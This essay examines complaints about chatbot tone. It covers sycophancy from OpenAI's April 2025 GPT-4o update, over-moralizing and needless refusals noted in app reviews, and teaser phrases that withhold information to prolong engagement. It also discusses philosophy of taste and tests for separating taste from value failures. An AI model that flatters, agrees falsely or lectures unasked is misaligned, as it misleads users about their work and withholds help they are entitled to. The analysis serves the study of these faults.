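# Complaints about chatbot tone: matters of taste and failures of value

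## How a chatbot gets its tone and what people complain about

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text. Tone is the manner of an answer, as distinct from its content. It includes how friendly, confident and long the answer is, and whether it adds unwanted advice. Users complain that chatbots flatter them, won't commit to a plain answer, or lecture them. They make a related complaint about pictures, when the system has to fill in details that the request left open and does so in a way they dislike.

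An answer can vary a great deal while its facts stay the same. For example, someone in Denver might ask why pasta takes longer to cook there than the packet says. The reason is that Denver is about 1,600 metres above sea level, where water boils at about 95 °C instead of 100 °C.

| Tone | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver, so pasta needs a few extra minutes. |
| Cheerful | What a great question! You've spotted something most home cooks never notice. Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver, so pasta needs a few extra minutes. Happy cooking! |
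| Hedged | Many factors could play a part, but water may boil at a somewhat lower temperature in Denver, perhaps around 95 °C, so pasta might need a few extra minutes. |
| Moralizing | Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver, so pasta needs a few extra minutes. Please be careful around boiling water, and remember to enjoy refined carbohydrates in moderation. |

Any of the four answers would be enough to cook the pasta, but they differ slightly in content. The cheerful one contains a claim about the person asking, for which the chatbot has no evidence, and the hedged one would leave a reader less sure of the boiling point than the physics warrants. Tone affects content in this way, which is a large part of why complaints about tone are hard to sort.

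### How training produces a tone

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting "base model" can continue a legal brief, a forum argument or a greeting card, but it has no consistent tone of its own.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o that April, describes the steps that follow. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model, training it further on a smaller set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model picks up habits of phrasing along with the content. If many of the example responses open with a compliment and end with an offer of more help, the model becomes more likely to do both.

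The next stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The scores come from several sources, called reward signals. OpenAI says these cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules, and whether users like them. It also says that the choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's final behaviour.

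A simplified example with two signals, correctness and user approval, shows why the weights matter for tone. Each signal runs from 0 to 1. A plain answer scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the plain answer scores higher overall, by 0.84 to 0.82. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.78, even though nobody has told the model to flatter and both signals measure something worth having. OpenAI does not give its real weights and may combine its signals in a more complicated way, but it suspects that a shift roughly like this was behind the flattery in the April 2025 update.

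The result is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts or their interests support. It differs from warmth, which is the degree to which wording leads a reader to infer friendliness and good intent. A chatbot can be warm and still point out that a user's sums are wrong.

The written rules belong to what may be called a behaviour standard, a developer's published document on how its model should act. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. These documents affect tone only through the training and testing that developers build around them. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the April 2025 update was still sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that, besides stating its goals, it needed strong tests of whether a model met them.

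Two more layers affect a chatbot's tone after training. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation, usually where the user can't see them. Editing it is the quickest way to change the tone because it requires no retraining, and OpenAI did this in April 2025 while it prepared to restore the older model.

Users can also adjust the tone themselves. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI introduced controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists on 19 December 2025, each with a choice of more, less or default. About a month earlier, it had added Professional, Candid and Quirky to its menu of base styles. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* presents these controls as a way to "keep the same capabilities" while changing the "vibe", which assumes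 that the two are fully separable. On a separate page about personalities, OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional replies, may override the style the user has picked. The same complaint from two users may therefore have different causes, one of which may be an instruction the user gave months ago and forgot.

### Four kinds of complaint

Complaints about cheerfulness and praise are the easiest to find in print. *The hard truth about AI at work?* (The Irish Times, 2026) complains that, judging by chatbots' answers, "all questions are great and all thoughts insightful". A Hindustan Times column from October 2026 objects to programs that repeat a request back, summarize their own summary and congratulate the customer on choosing an appointment slot. Eastwood (2026) states the complaint in the title, *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile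 tone*.

These are professional writers who need material for their columns, so they show that the irritation exists but say little about how many people share it. They also disagree about who is to blame. The Irish Times columnist is reluctant to blame the technology companies alone and thinks the bots reflect an office culture that already relies on flattery, including from human executive coaches who tell clients that they are amazing.

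F-Secure (2026), a security company, quotes a British woman aged between 45 and 54 who says that when she corrects a chatbot and it replies "of course, you are right", she doubts its reliability overall. Her objection to a stock phrase is also about whether she can trust the chatbot, which is not obviously true of the columnists' complaint about compliments.

The second kind of complaint is that chatbots hedge too much, meaning that they weaken too many claims with words or clauses such as "may" or "it depends". A search found no real, attributable example of this complaint, but it did find the opposite one. The Hindustan Times column complains that bots aren't trained to say "I don't know", and it quotes Hitesh Motwani, who trains people in generative AI, as saying that training "rewards sounding sure, not being right". The two complaints are compatible, because a chatbot can over-qualify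 what it has right and also state what it has wrong with confidence.

Moralizing means giving moral or protective advice that the user did not ask for and the situation does not call for. It is closely related to refusal, and people often complain about the two together. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) reproduces a review by someone who had enjoyed an app for almost a year until notices began to interrupt "the most normal conversations" to say that the messages did not meet the guidelines. The reviewer insists twice that the conversations were normal. The core of the complaint is feeling accused of something, whether or not the app finally answered.

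The fourth kind of complaint concerns defaults in generated images, meaning what a system does when the request leaves a choice open. AlMulla and colleagues print two examples. One user of a photo app writes: "It showed my dark skined friend as white and we tried 5 times". A user of another app, which redraws pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, says that the art style did not come out as it should have. The first app was supposed to work from the friend's actual appearance, so skin colour was not an open choice, and a default seems to have overridden the friend's real skin colour. The second complaint can't be classified without the picture, because the app may have missed the style it advertises, or it may have produced that style when the reviewer wanted something else.

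### How complaints reach developers

Developers learn about most dissatisfaction through clicks. ChatGPT lets users mark an answer with a thumb up or down, and OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the click doesn't identify the problem, which may have been a wrong date, a long preamble or the exclamation mark. A thumbs-up has a worse defect, since user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Users who enjoy an undeserved compliment rate it highly, and if the developer uses those ratings in training, the chatbot gives more such compliments.

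In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Keeping the question the same removes some of the noise. OpenAI uses these comparisons, along with ratings and patterns of use, in A/B tests, which give a candidate model to a small share of users before release. But a comparison records only what a user prefers at that moment, so it can't show whether praise that pleases at first starts to grate by the fiftieth conversation. In 2025, OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

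Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". These catch problems that the metrics miss, such as a model that feels slightly off. But there are few testers, they know the Model Spec well, and OpenAI says their work involves "an element of judgment and taste".

App-store reviews are public and consist of sentences rather than clicks, but they often lack evidence. AlMulla and colleagues coded 96 replies from developers and found that 30% asked the reviewer for more information, which they attribute to users reporting bad outputs without including the prompt, the response or a screenshot. Only two of the 96 replies announced a fix. Developers also answer some subjects far more than others. Their replies to reviews about content rules and censorship rose from 3% in 2019 to 20% in 2026, while replies to reviews about emotional attachment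 to a chatbot fell from 55% in 2022 to below 2% after 2024.

Posts on social media often include a screenshot, which reviews lack. But the poster has chosen the most striking answer out of perhaps hundreds, and the image may leave out the earlier conversation, the user's settings or the prompt that produced it. How widely a post spreads depends on how funny or alarming it is. Cancelled subscriptions cost the company money, so it has reason to notice them, but it learns the cause only if the customer volunteers it, and people on free plans have nothing to cancel. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions neither posts nor cancellations among its measures, and it is hard to know from outside how much weight developers give them.

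All these channels except the expert testers depend on users being dissatisfied. A user who is happy that a chatbot praised their bad business plan gives the response a thumbs-up.

### What the existing counts contain

A limited search found no survey or study of app reviews that counts complaints by these four kinds, though one may exist. Several large studies come close enough to be worth checking, and they show where complaints about tone would go uncounted.

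*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed 17,012 English-language reviews of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from September 2025 to May 2026. Software grouped the reviews into 24 topics by similarity of wording. The paper lists 20 of these topics, and none is tone. Sign-in trouble accounts for 566 reviews, message limits for 402 and pricing for 388. The topic closest to warmth is a group of 84 reviews of Microsoft's Copilot whose typical words include "love" and "friend".

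The analysis could have missed complaints about tone. The software left 27% of the reviews without a topic. It did well on subjects with their own vocabulary, such as accounts and subscriptions, but badly on abstract ones such as trust, where its labels almost never matched those of human readers. Complaints about tone have no fixed vocabulary (one person writes "servile", another "fake", another "shut up"), so the software would probably not group them together. None of the twelve categories that the human readers used covered tone.

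The much larger study by AlMulla and colleagues covers 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps, which a language model sorted by topic with 91% accuracy on a hand-checked sample. Again tone has no category of its own. It presumably falls under "AI performance", where 15% of a coded sample commented on conversational quality, but those comments include praise as well as complaints and cover much besides manner. Two other categories relate to the kinds of complaint set out above. Content policy and censorship drew 12,299 reviews in Apple's store, with an average of 2.4 stars, though these concern blocked content and privacy more than lectures. Inclusivity, which includes gender and ethnic bias in generated content, drew 743, with an average of 2.3 stars. In Google's store such reviews were too rare to form a category. A third study, *What Users Value and Critique* (2025), sorts complaints about AI-powered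 apps into 15 topics, the largest being faulty scanners, access and pricing, and the AI's failure to understand.

There is one rough figure for moralizing, drawn from messages to chatbots instead of reviews. Searchable, a British company that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers, studied when people lose their temper with chatbots. Its main finding, according to Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026), is that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbot. TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* reports that the most common triggers were failures at the task: not doing what the user asked (19%), giving a wrong answer (18%) or misunderstanding the request (15%). A Russian account of the study, CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026), adds that 8% of abusive messages came straight after a flat refusal or a lecture on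 safety rules, but this figure does not separate the two. The 8 million messages came from volunteers, and counting abuse misses people who find a chatbot's cheerfulness tiresome but never insult it.

So the public complaints are vivid, but the counts barely capture them. This leaves open whether an objection to a chatbot's tone reflects a difference in taste, in which neither the user nor the developer need be mistaken, or a fault in the system's honesty or in what the developer trained it to value. It also leaves open why these complaints have become so prominent when nobody seems to have measured how common they are or how much harm underlies them.

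## What separates a matter of taste from a value failure

Some people like a chatbot to greet them with enthusiasm and others find it grating. If neither group has misunderstood anything, it seems odd to tell either that it is wrong. Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines it as a case where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the two painters' work well and have thought about it. Each may hold the view she ought to hold, in which case she would be making a mistake if she changed her mind.

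A complaint about tone is a matter of taste when people can disagree about the tone without either side being wrong, because each is reporting what suits them.

The idea of faultless disagreement is harder to defend than it looks, and Kölbel sets out a short proof that it is impossible. Suppose A believes a claim and B believes its negation. One of these beliefs must be false, and believing something false is a mistake, so either A or B has made a mistake. By this argument, if the irritated columnist thinks the chatbot's greeting is too cheerful and the contented user thinks it isn't, one of them must be wrong.

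Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, argues that if each speaker is talking only about themselves, so that "too cheerful" means "too cheerful for me", their disagreement disappears. If John says that the chili is tasty and Mary says "No, it isn't", she contradicts him. But "tasty to John" and "not tasty to Mary" are compatible. Lasersohn proposes that John and Mary are discussing the same claim, but that its truth varies from person to person, much as the truth of "it is raining" varies from hour to hour. Mary then contradicts John, although each says something true relative to their own tastes. Kölbel defends a similar view.

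Realists about taste accept the proof and conclude that one party is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this does not explain why people treat some disputes differently from others. Two people who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that someone has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Some realists reply that both parties to a taste dispute may have reasoned without fault even though one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method should lead anyone to a false belief. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) argues that realism is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste.

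We can sort complaints about chatbots without settling this argument. We need only the difference between matters of taste and matters of fact, which Kölbel calls an undeniable feature of how people talk. Lasersohn illustrates it with two remarks about a pot of chili. "The chili is tasty" expresses a personal taste. "The chili contains pork" may also be an opinion, formed by tasting, but whether the pot contains pork is a matter of fact. Complaints about tone often combine the two. Someone who says that a chatbot gushed over their essay may mean that they dislike exclamation marks, or that the chatbot told them the essay was ready to submit when it wasn't.

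Lasersohn offers no firm criteria for deciding which words express personal taste, and he deliberately leaves "good" and "beautiful" aside. The words people use to complain about chatbots are at least as hard to classify. Calling a chatbot "servile", "preachy" or "fake" both expresses displeasure and alleges a fault. Knowing that the complaint is about manners doesn't help much either. In Wright's *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), the everyday belief in faultless disagreement covers food, comedy and "some values of social propriety", but that phrase doesn't specify which values.

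### Better and worse judges

Kölbel accepts that some disputes about taste involve a mistake. If Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling but has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, a photograph might change his mind. Similarly, someone who thinks Claude is cold because of one screenshot, or who has forgotten asking ChatGPT to be formal, may judge differently after a second look.

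The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that some people are better judges of taste than others because they have good sense, fine discrimination, long practice, wide experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice. For Hume, the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. He illustrates fine discrimination with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

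An experienced editor might be in the same position as those two men. She has read thousands of drafts and notices that the chatbot's compliment about a "compelling voice" would fit any essay, while a student reading it for the first time is pleased. Her irritation is a reaction of taste, but she may have detected a real fault, because the student learns nothing from praise that would fit any essay. OpenAI's expert testers are roughly this kind of judge.

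Hume also conceded that some differences remain after all this refinement and that neither side is to blame for them. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age.

A complaint can come with an argument and still be about taste. *Disputing Taste* points out that arguments about art can turn into long exchanges in which people offer and withdraw reasons. A user who objects to long greetings because they fill the screen of a small phone has a good reason, but it doesn't apply to someone who reads on a large monitor.

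### How far people differ over tone

The technology journalist Becca Caddy found constant praise from chatbots annoying, then met people who love it. The headline of Caddy (2026), *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, suggests that people can recognize flattery and still enjoy it.

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) asked 150 people to plan a trip to New York with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 50 people to each of three versions, which had five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) all set to low, all to medium or all to high. Participants had ten minutes, according to Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* (2026). When asked about cultural activities in Manhattan, all three versions suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art.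 The low version did so in one flat sentence, while the high version first exclaimed over Manhattan, calling it "a cultural playground".

Participants then rated their chatbot's intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness, how human it seemed, how much they enjoyed using it and whether they would adopt it. The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six measures, but it clearly beat the high version only on intelligence and likeability. Desai's explanation is that people dislike it when someone tries too hard.

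The part of the study closest to faultless disagreement concerns how well the chatbot's personality matched the user's. Each participant had filled in a personality questionnaire, so Rahman and Desai could measure the distance between the user's five scores and the chatbot's five settings. They squared the gap on each trait, added the squares, took the square root and rescaled the result. People tended to rate the chatbot higher when the distance was smaller. Gaps in extraversion and conscientiousness lowered ratings most widely, and gaps in openness hardly mattered.

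This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the three versions. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but not the match, which depended on each person's personality. The medium chatbot is also the nearest match for anyone with middling scores, so the appeal of similarity is hard to separate from the appeal of moderation. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Rahman and Desai cite one in which people preferred a character whose personality complemented their own, and another in which matching a health assistant to its users brought no significant benefit.

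Groups can differ in how well they perform with a given tone, as well as in how much they like it. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one. The friendly style raised satisfaction, but only women had higher task completion rates with it. If that finding holds up, a single default tone could serve one group worse even though nobody in either group is mistaken about what suits them.

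A complaint can be widespread and still be a matter of taste. Northeastern Global News reports that Rahman and Desai's tests found several popular chatbots had high default settings on many of the traits. Those models are now old, but the finding suggests that developers may have irritated many users simply by setting the defaults higher than the average user likes. OpenAI has kept adjusting its default tone, which does not have to mean it was correcting errors. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational on 22 January 2026 and, less than three weeks later, made the same model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone".

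A tone that a user enjoys can still harm them if it leads them to trust the assistant too much. Rahman told Northeastern Global News that an assistant's personality shapes how much people trust it, even if they don't notice. If a talkative user trusts a talkative chatbot more than an equally accurate terse one, the extra trust has no basis in the answers. Desai sees potential for manipulation here, particularly in products designed as companions.

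### What makes a fault a value failure

A value failure is behaviour that is wrong by a standard that does not depend on whether the user likes it, such as truthfulness or the user's welfare. If a chatbot tells the owner of a failing shop that his accounts look healthy, the answer is unacceptable even if he is relieved to hear it. The term does not imply that a chatbot holds values as a person does. It covers three faults that need different repairs.

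Sometimes the written aim is wrong. A company might tell its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible and get one that ends every answer on a cliffhanger. Training would have worked as intended, and testing the model against its instructions would not reveal the problem. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec commits the company to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. A written aim can also leave something out. The Model Spec had no section discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant until OpenAI added one in October 2025.

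In other cases, developers have the right aim but training rewards something else. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. OpenAI describes other ways a model can depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new rule, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It might learn to correct bad arithmetic, for example, without learning to be candid in general, and so go on praising bad poems.

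Some of these gaps are expected, because OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios covering the document's rules to measure the gaps. Such tests can find where a model departs from the rules, but a model that faithfully followed a bad rule would still pass.

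The third fault is that the system misled someone. This fault is defined by its effect on a person, whatever happened in training, so it can overlap with either of the other two. It also differs from ordinary error. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle may have used a bad source. It is dishonest when it claims more support than it has, as when it calls a business plan "ready for investors" after checking only the spelling.

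In a fourth case, users disagree about values and nothing has malfunctioned. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. It wants the model to help with the plan, and it counts opening with ethical questions about tobacco as a violation because the user did not ask for them. A doctor who treats lung cancer might well think the model should raise those questions first. If ChatGPT writes the plan without comment, the doctor's complaint is serious, but it is about a policy that the model followed correctly.

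This is not quite a matter of taste, because the doctor is concerned about other people's lungs rather than her own preferences. A setting that added ethical questions to her own conversations would not satisfy her. She thinks OpenAI is wrong, and OpenAI presumably disagrees. OpenAI says that its models often work in areas where everyone cannot agree on a single moral answer. Joanne Jang, who works on model behaviour there, similarly said in remarks quoted by The Decoder that no one set of behaviour standards will please the whole world.

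This case is hard to tell from a wrong aim, since anyone who dislikes a policy can call it faulty. It helps to ask whether the critic can appeal to a standard that the developer also accepts. A rule telling a chatbot to invent reassuring statistics would conflict with the truthfulness that OpenAI professes. The tobacco rule conflicts with the doctor's view of how to weigh public health against the freedom to ask for help without a lecture, and OpenAI openly weighs the two differently. A published standard is useful even to people who reject it because, as OpenAI notes, it helps them tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

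### Five tests

A complaint rarely contains enough information to classify it using the definitions alone. Five questions help, though each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

One way to tell the two apart is to rewrite the answer in neutral words, keeping all its claims, and see whether the fault remains. The cheerful answer about pasta in Denver has nothing objectionable left once the compliment and the "Happy cooking!" are removed. But "Amazing work, this is ready for investors!" becomes "This plan is ready for investors", which is just as false if the plan includes no costs.

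The test can miss faults that lie in the wording. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A neutral rewrite would remove both the phrase and the fault, so the test would class the complaint as a matter of taste. But if the chatbot was withholding something useful to get another message from the user, it was working against the user's interests. The test also has trouble with words such as "certainly" and "possibly", which are part of both the tone and the content of an answer.

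A reversal test means asking a chatbot the same question twice, once with the user in favour of something and once with the user against it, to see whether its verdict changes to match the user's view. Someone might submit a short story with the remark "I think this is my best work" and then resubmit it with "I think this one failed". The story hasn't changed, so a chatbot that calls it excellent the first time and weak the second is following the author's opinion.

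How the user presents the relationship matters. Researchers at Northeastern University found that sycophancy depends a good deal on how personal the exchange is, and that a model stays more independent when it acts as an adviser (Northeastern Global News, 2026). A chatbot that passes the test in a businesslike conversation could therefore fail it in a friendly one.

The test gives a false alarm when the user's view is itself evidence. If a woman asks whether to accept a job in another city, good advice should depend on whether she says she longs to move or dreads it.

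One test is whether the behaviour would still be wrong if the user liked it. An emoji isn't a problem for a user who enjoys emoji, but false reassurance about a lump under the skin is wrong even if the user welcomes it. This test follows most directly from the definition of a value failure, and it is especially useful for judging praise that pleases the person it misleads.

Asking whether a tone would have been fine if the user had liked it fails as a test when consent makes the difference. OpenAI says that if a user asks ChatGPT to "roast" them (insult them for fun), the model should generally do it despite a default rule against abuse. The same insults would be wrong if they came unprompted in reply to a question about a tax form. The test would count them as a matter of taste because they would have been fine if the user had liked them, but rudeness can wrong a person as well as displease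 them.

One test is whether a user setting would resolve the complaint. If someone finds ChatGPT too warm, turns the warmth down and is satisfied, the complaint was probably about taste. This test also draws on a judgement developers have already made, because their behaviour standards separate what users may change from what they may not.

OpenAI does this by giving each rule a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Neither users nor outside developers can override root or system rules. Users can override user-level rules only by asking explicitly, while hints in the conversation can also override guideline-level rules. OpenAI puts tone and style at guideline level and truthfulness and objectivity at user level, because it does not want a model's account of the facts to "quietly drift based on vibes". *On OpenAI's Model Spec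 2.0* gives the levels of some narrower rules in the February 2025 version. The notes on later revisions, the latest in August 2026, list no changes to those levels, though they are only summaries.

| Level | Rules that bear on tone | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Avoid language that could isolate people or foster emotional reliance | Nothing |
| User | Be truthful and objective; don't lie; don't be sycophantic | Can override by explicit instruction |
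| Guideline | Use a suitable tone and style; express uncertainty | Can override by explicit instruction or by the way they write |

The levels in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) do not neatly separate taste from honesty. Avoiding emotional reliance is partly a matter of tone, but it is at the top level, which nobody can switch off. Expressing uncertainty is at the bottom with formatting and friendliness, although adding or removing "probably" can change whether a sentence is true. A user's choice of personality may not override anything above guideline level, so picking a warm style does not amount to asking for flattery.

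Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also treats manner as adjustable. Users can ask Claude for harsh feedback or crude language, and they can ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. The constitution is stricter about honesty. Anthropic says honesty is not an absolute constraint but comes close, and the constitution tells Claude to avoid even the white lies that many people consider polite. This rule applies only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so users can still ask for fiction or a one-sided essay.

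The settings test fails when the person who needs the setting has no reason to look for it. A sceptical user who notices false praise can choose ChatGPT's Candid style, and if the praise stops, her complaint looks like one about taste. A novelist who believes the same praise will leave the settings alone and send the manuscript to thirty agents. The test can also misclassify a matter of taste as a value failure. Eastwood, the columnist who has told AI countless times to drop its servile tone, may have a complaint about taste even though no instruction has fixed it yet. The chatbot's failure to follow the instruction is a separate fault.

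Matters of taste and value failures differ partly in who is harmed and whether they can tell. A person who dislikes a chatbot's jokes notices the irritation immediately. Bad advice often does its harm later or to someone else. If a chatbot assures a man that his angry letter to his sister is fair and measured, he may feel better for an evening, but the letter may hurt her when she reads it.

Bad effects on other people are not a reliable sign of a value failure, though. If a chatbot writes a party invitation with eleven exclamation marks, and the host loves it but forty guests dislike it, the tone is still a matter of taste, even though the guests had no say in it. Encouragement that leads a user to waste a year on a hopeless invention is a value failure even if it harms no one else.

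### When praise stops carrying information

All five tests start from a particular answer, but some faults show up only across many answers. Praise is the clearest example. An assistant might review 100 sound business plans and 100 unsound ones. It praises 95 of the sound plans, which seems generous but fair, but it also praises 90 of the unsound ones.

A user who receives praise from this assistant wants to know how likely it is that the plan is sound. Out of 200 plans the assistant praises 185, and 95 of those are sound:

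95 ÷ (95 + 90) ≈ 0.51

The user began by giving the plan a 50% chance of being sound, and the praise raised that to 51%. Another assistant could use exactly the same cheerful sentences but praise 80 of the 100 sound plans and 20 of the 100 unsound ones. Of the 100 plans it praises, 80 are sound, so its praise raises the chance from 50% to 80%. The table also includes an invented gloomy assistant that praises hardly anything.

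| Assistant | Sound plans praised | Unsound plans praised | Chance the plan is sound after praise | Chance the plan is sound without praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises nearly everything | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 51% | 33% |
| Cheerful but selective | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Gloomy | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 67% | 49% |

The gloomy assistant's usual verdict is nearly as useless as the first assistant's. It withholds praise from 185 of the 200 plans, and a user who gets no praise should still think the plan is about as likely to be good as bad. The problem with the first assistant is therefore how little its praise depends on whether the plan is good, rather than its cheerfulness.

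The difference can cost the user money. Suppose a café would cost £10,000 to open and would return £16,000 if the plan is sound and nothing if it isn't. With an 80% chance of success, the expected return is £12,800, a gain of £2,800. With a 51% chance, it is about £8,200, a loss of about £1,800. A user who takes the first assistant's praise to mean what the second's would will go ahead with a bad investment.

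No single conversation would reveal this fault. When the first assistant praises a sound plan, the praise is deserved, and a neutral rewrite of it leaves nothing false. The reversal test may also miss the fault, because an assistant that praises nearly every plan will often do so whichever view the user states. Finding the fault requires testing the assistant on plans that someone else has already judged sound or unsound, and counting how many of each it praises.

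How much the praise misleads depends on what the user expects. Nobody who receives a letter beginning "Dear Sir" concludes that the writer is fond of him. If everyone knew that the first assistant praised nearly everything, "brilliant plan" would be a similar formula, and whether to open with it would be a matter of taste. The user would still lack a useful review of the plan, but he wouldn't mistake the praise for one.

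## Cheerfulness, praise and agreement

A user who calls a chatbot sycophantic may be objecting to its exclamation marks, its compliments or its habit of agreeing with the user. These often occur together, but each can occur alone. Suppose someone types "15% of 80 is 14, right?" The correct answer is 12.

| Reply | Cheerful? | Praises the user? | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi there! Happy to look at that for you! It's 12. | Yes | No | No |
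| You were sensible to check. It's 12. | No | Yes | No |
| Yes, 14. | No | No | Yes |

Only the curt last reply leaves the user with the wrong number.

A reply can be cheerful without judging anybody, but praise is a judgement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define it in *Sycophantic Praise* as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. By that definition, "That is a brilliant insight" is praise, while "I understand why you feel that way" is not, because it accepts a feeling without rating the user.

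A chatbot can agree with what a user claims or with what a user has done. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) counts agreement with a claim as sycophantic when the claim is false and the model would otherwise have given a different answer, and as genuine when the claim is true. The paper also cites evidence that undue praise and undue agreement arise from different mechanisms inside a model, so a developer could reduce one without reducing the other.

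Agreement with a user's conduct is harder to check, because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define social sycophancy as affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image more than is warranted. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

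### Is flattery only a form of words?

A defender of effusive chatbots could argue that a stock compliment such as "Great question!" misleads no one because, like "Dear Sir" in a letter, it asserts nothing and readers discount it.

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about human manners. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he called polite shows of affection and respect a permissible illusion, because everyone understands that they aren't sincere. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he asked whether signing a letter "your obedient servant" counts as a lie, and remarked that it deceives nobody. He then gave a harder case, in which an author asks a reader how he likes the author's book and will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant left open whether the reader may say what the author wants to hear. The same question arises whenever somebody pastes a short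 story into ChatGPT and asks for an opinion.

"Great question!" can be a lie only if it is an assertion. On the traditional definition, a liar asserts something he believes to be false and intends to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson, in *The Definition of Lying* (2006), drops the intention to deceive and requires instead that the speaker vouch for the statement's truth. A compliment that a chatbot attaches to every question is not a lie under either definition, because it doesn't vouch for anything. It is also doubtful that a language model has the kind of beliefs lying requires. A better term may be "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) uses for talk produced without concern for whether it is true. A compliment attached to every question is at least produced without regard to the question.

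The defence weakens as the compliment becomes more specific. "You've spotted something most home cooks never notice", from the cheerful answer about pasta in Denver, is a claim about home cooks. In a similar example, Vennemeyer and colleagues presented Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a user, a therapist, who defended the morality of being a physician with the thin remark that "being there seems better than walking away". The model called this an answer "that most people would not arrive at naturally", though nothing supported that comparison. Anthropic's rule against white lies would presumably allow a bare "Great question!" but not this comparison.

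A stock phrase can also become a claim during a conversation. A user who asks "Was it really a great question?" no longer treats the phrase as a greeting, and a chatbot that answers "Yes, unusually perceptive" is making a claim about the quality of the question.

The premise that readers discount flattery is weaker than the premise about ritual compliments. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite experiments, the earliest from 1997, in which praise from a computer affected people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognized it as insincere. They also cite work suggesting that people rarely suspect an AI of praising them for strategic reasons. A shopper discounts a salesman's praise of a coat because she knows he wants to sell it, but users may not look for a comparable motive in a chatbot. Warnings might not help either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*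 (2026) cites a study by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues whose title reports that warning labels change how people perceive sycophantic AI "but not its influence".

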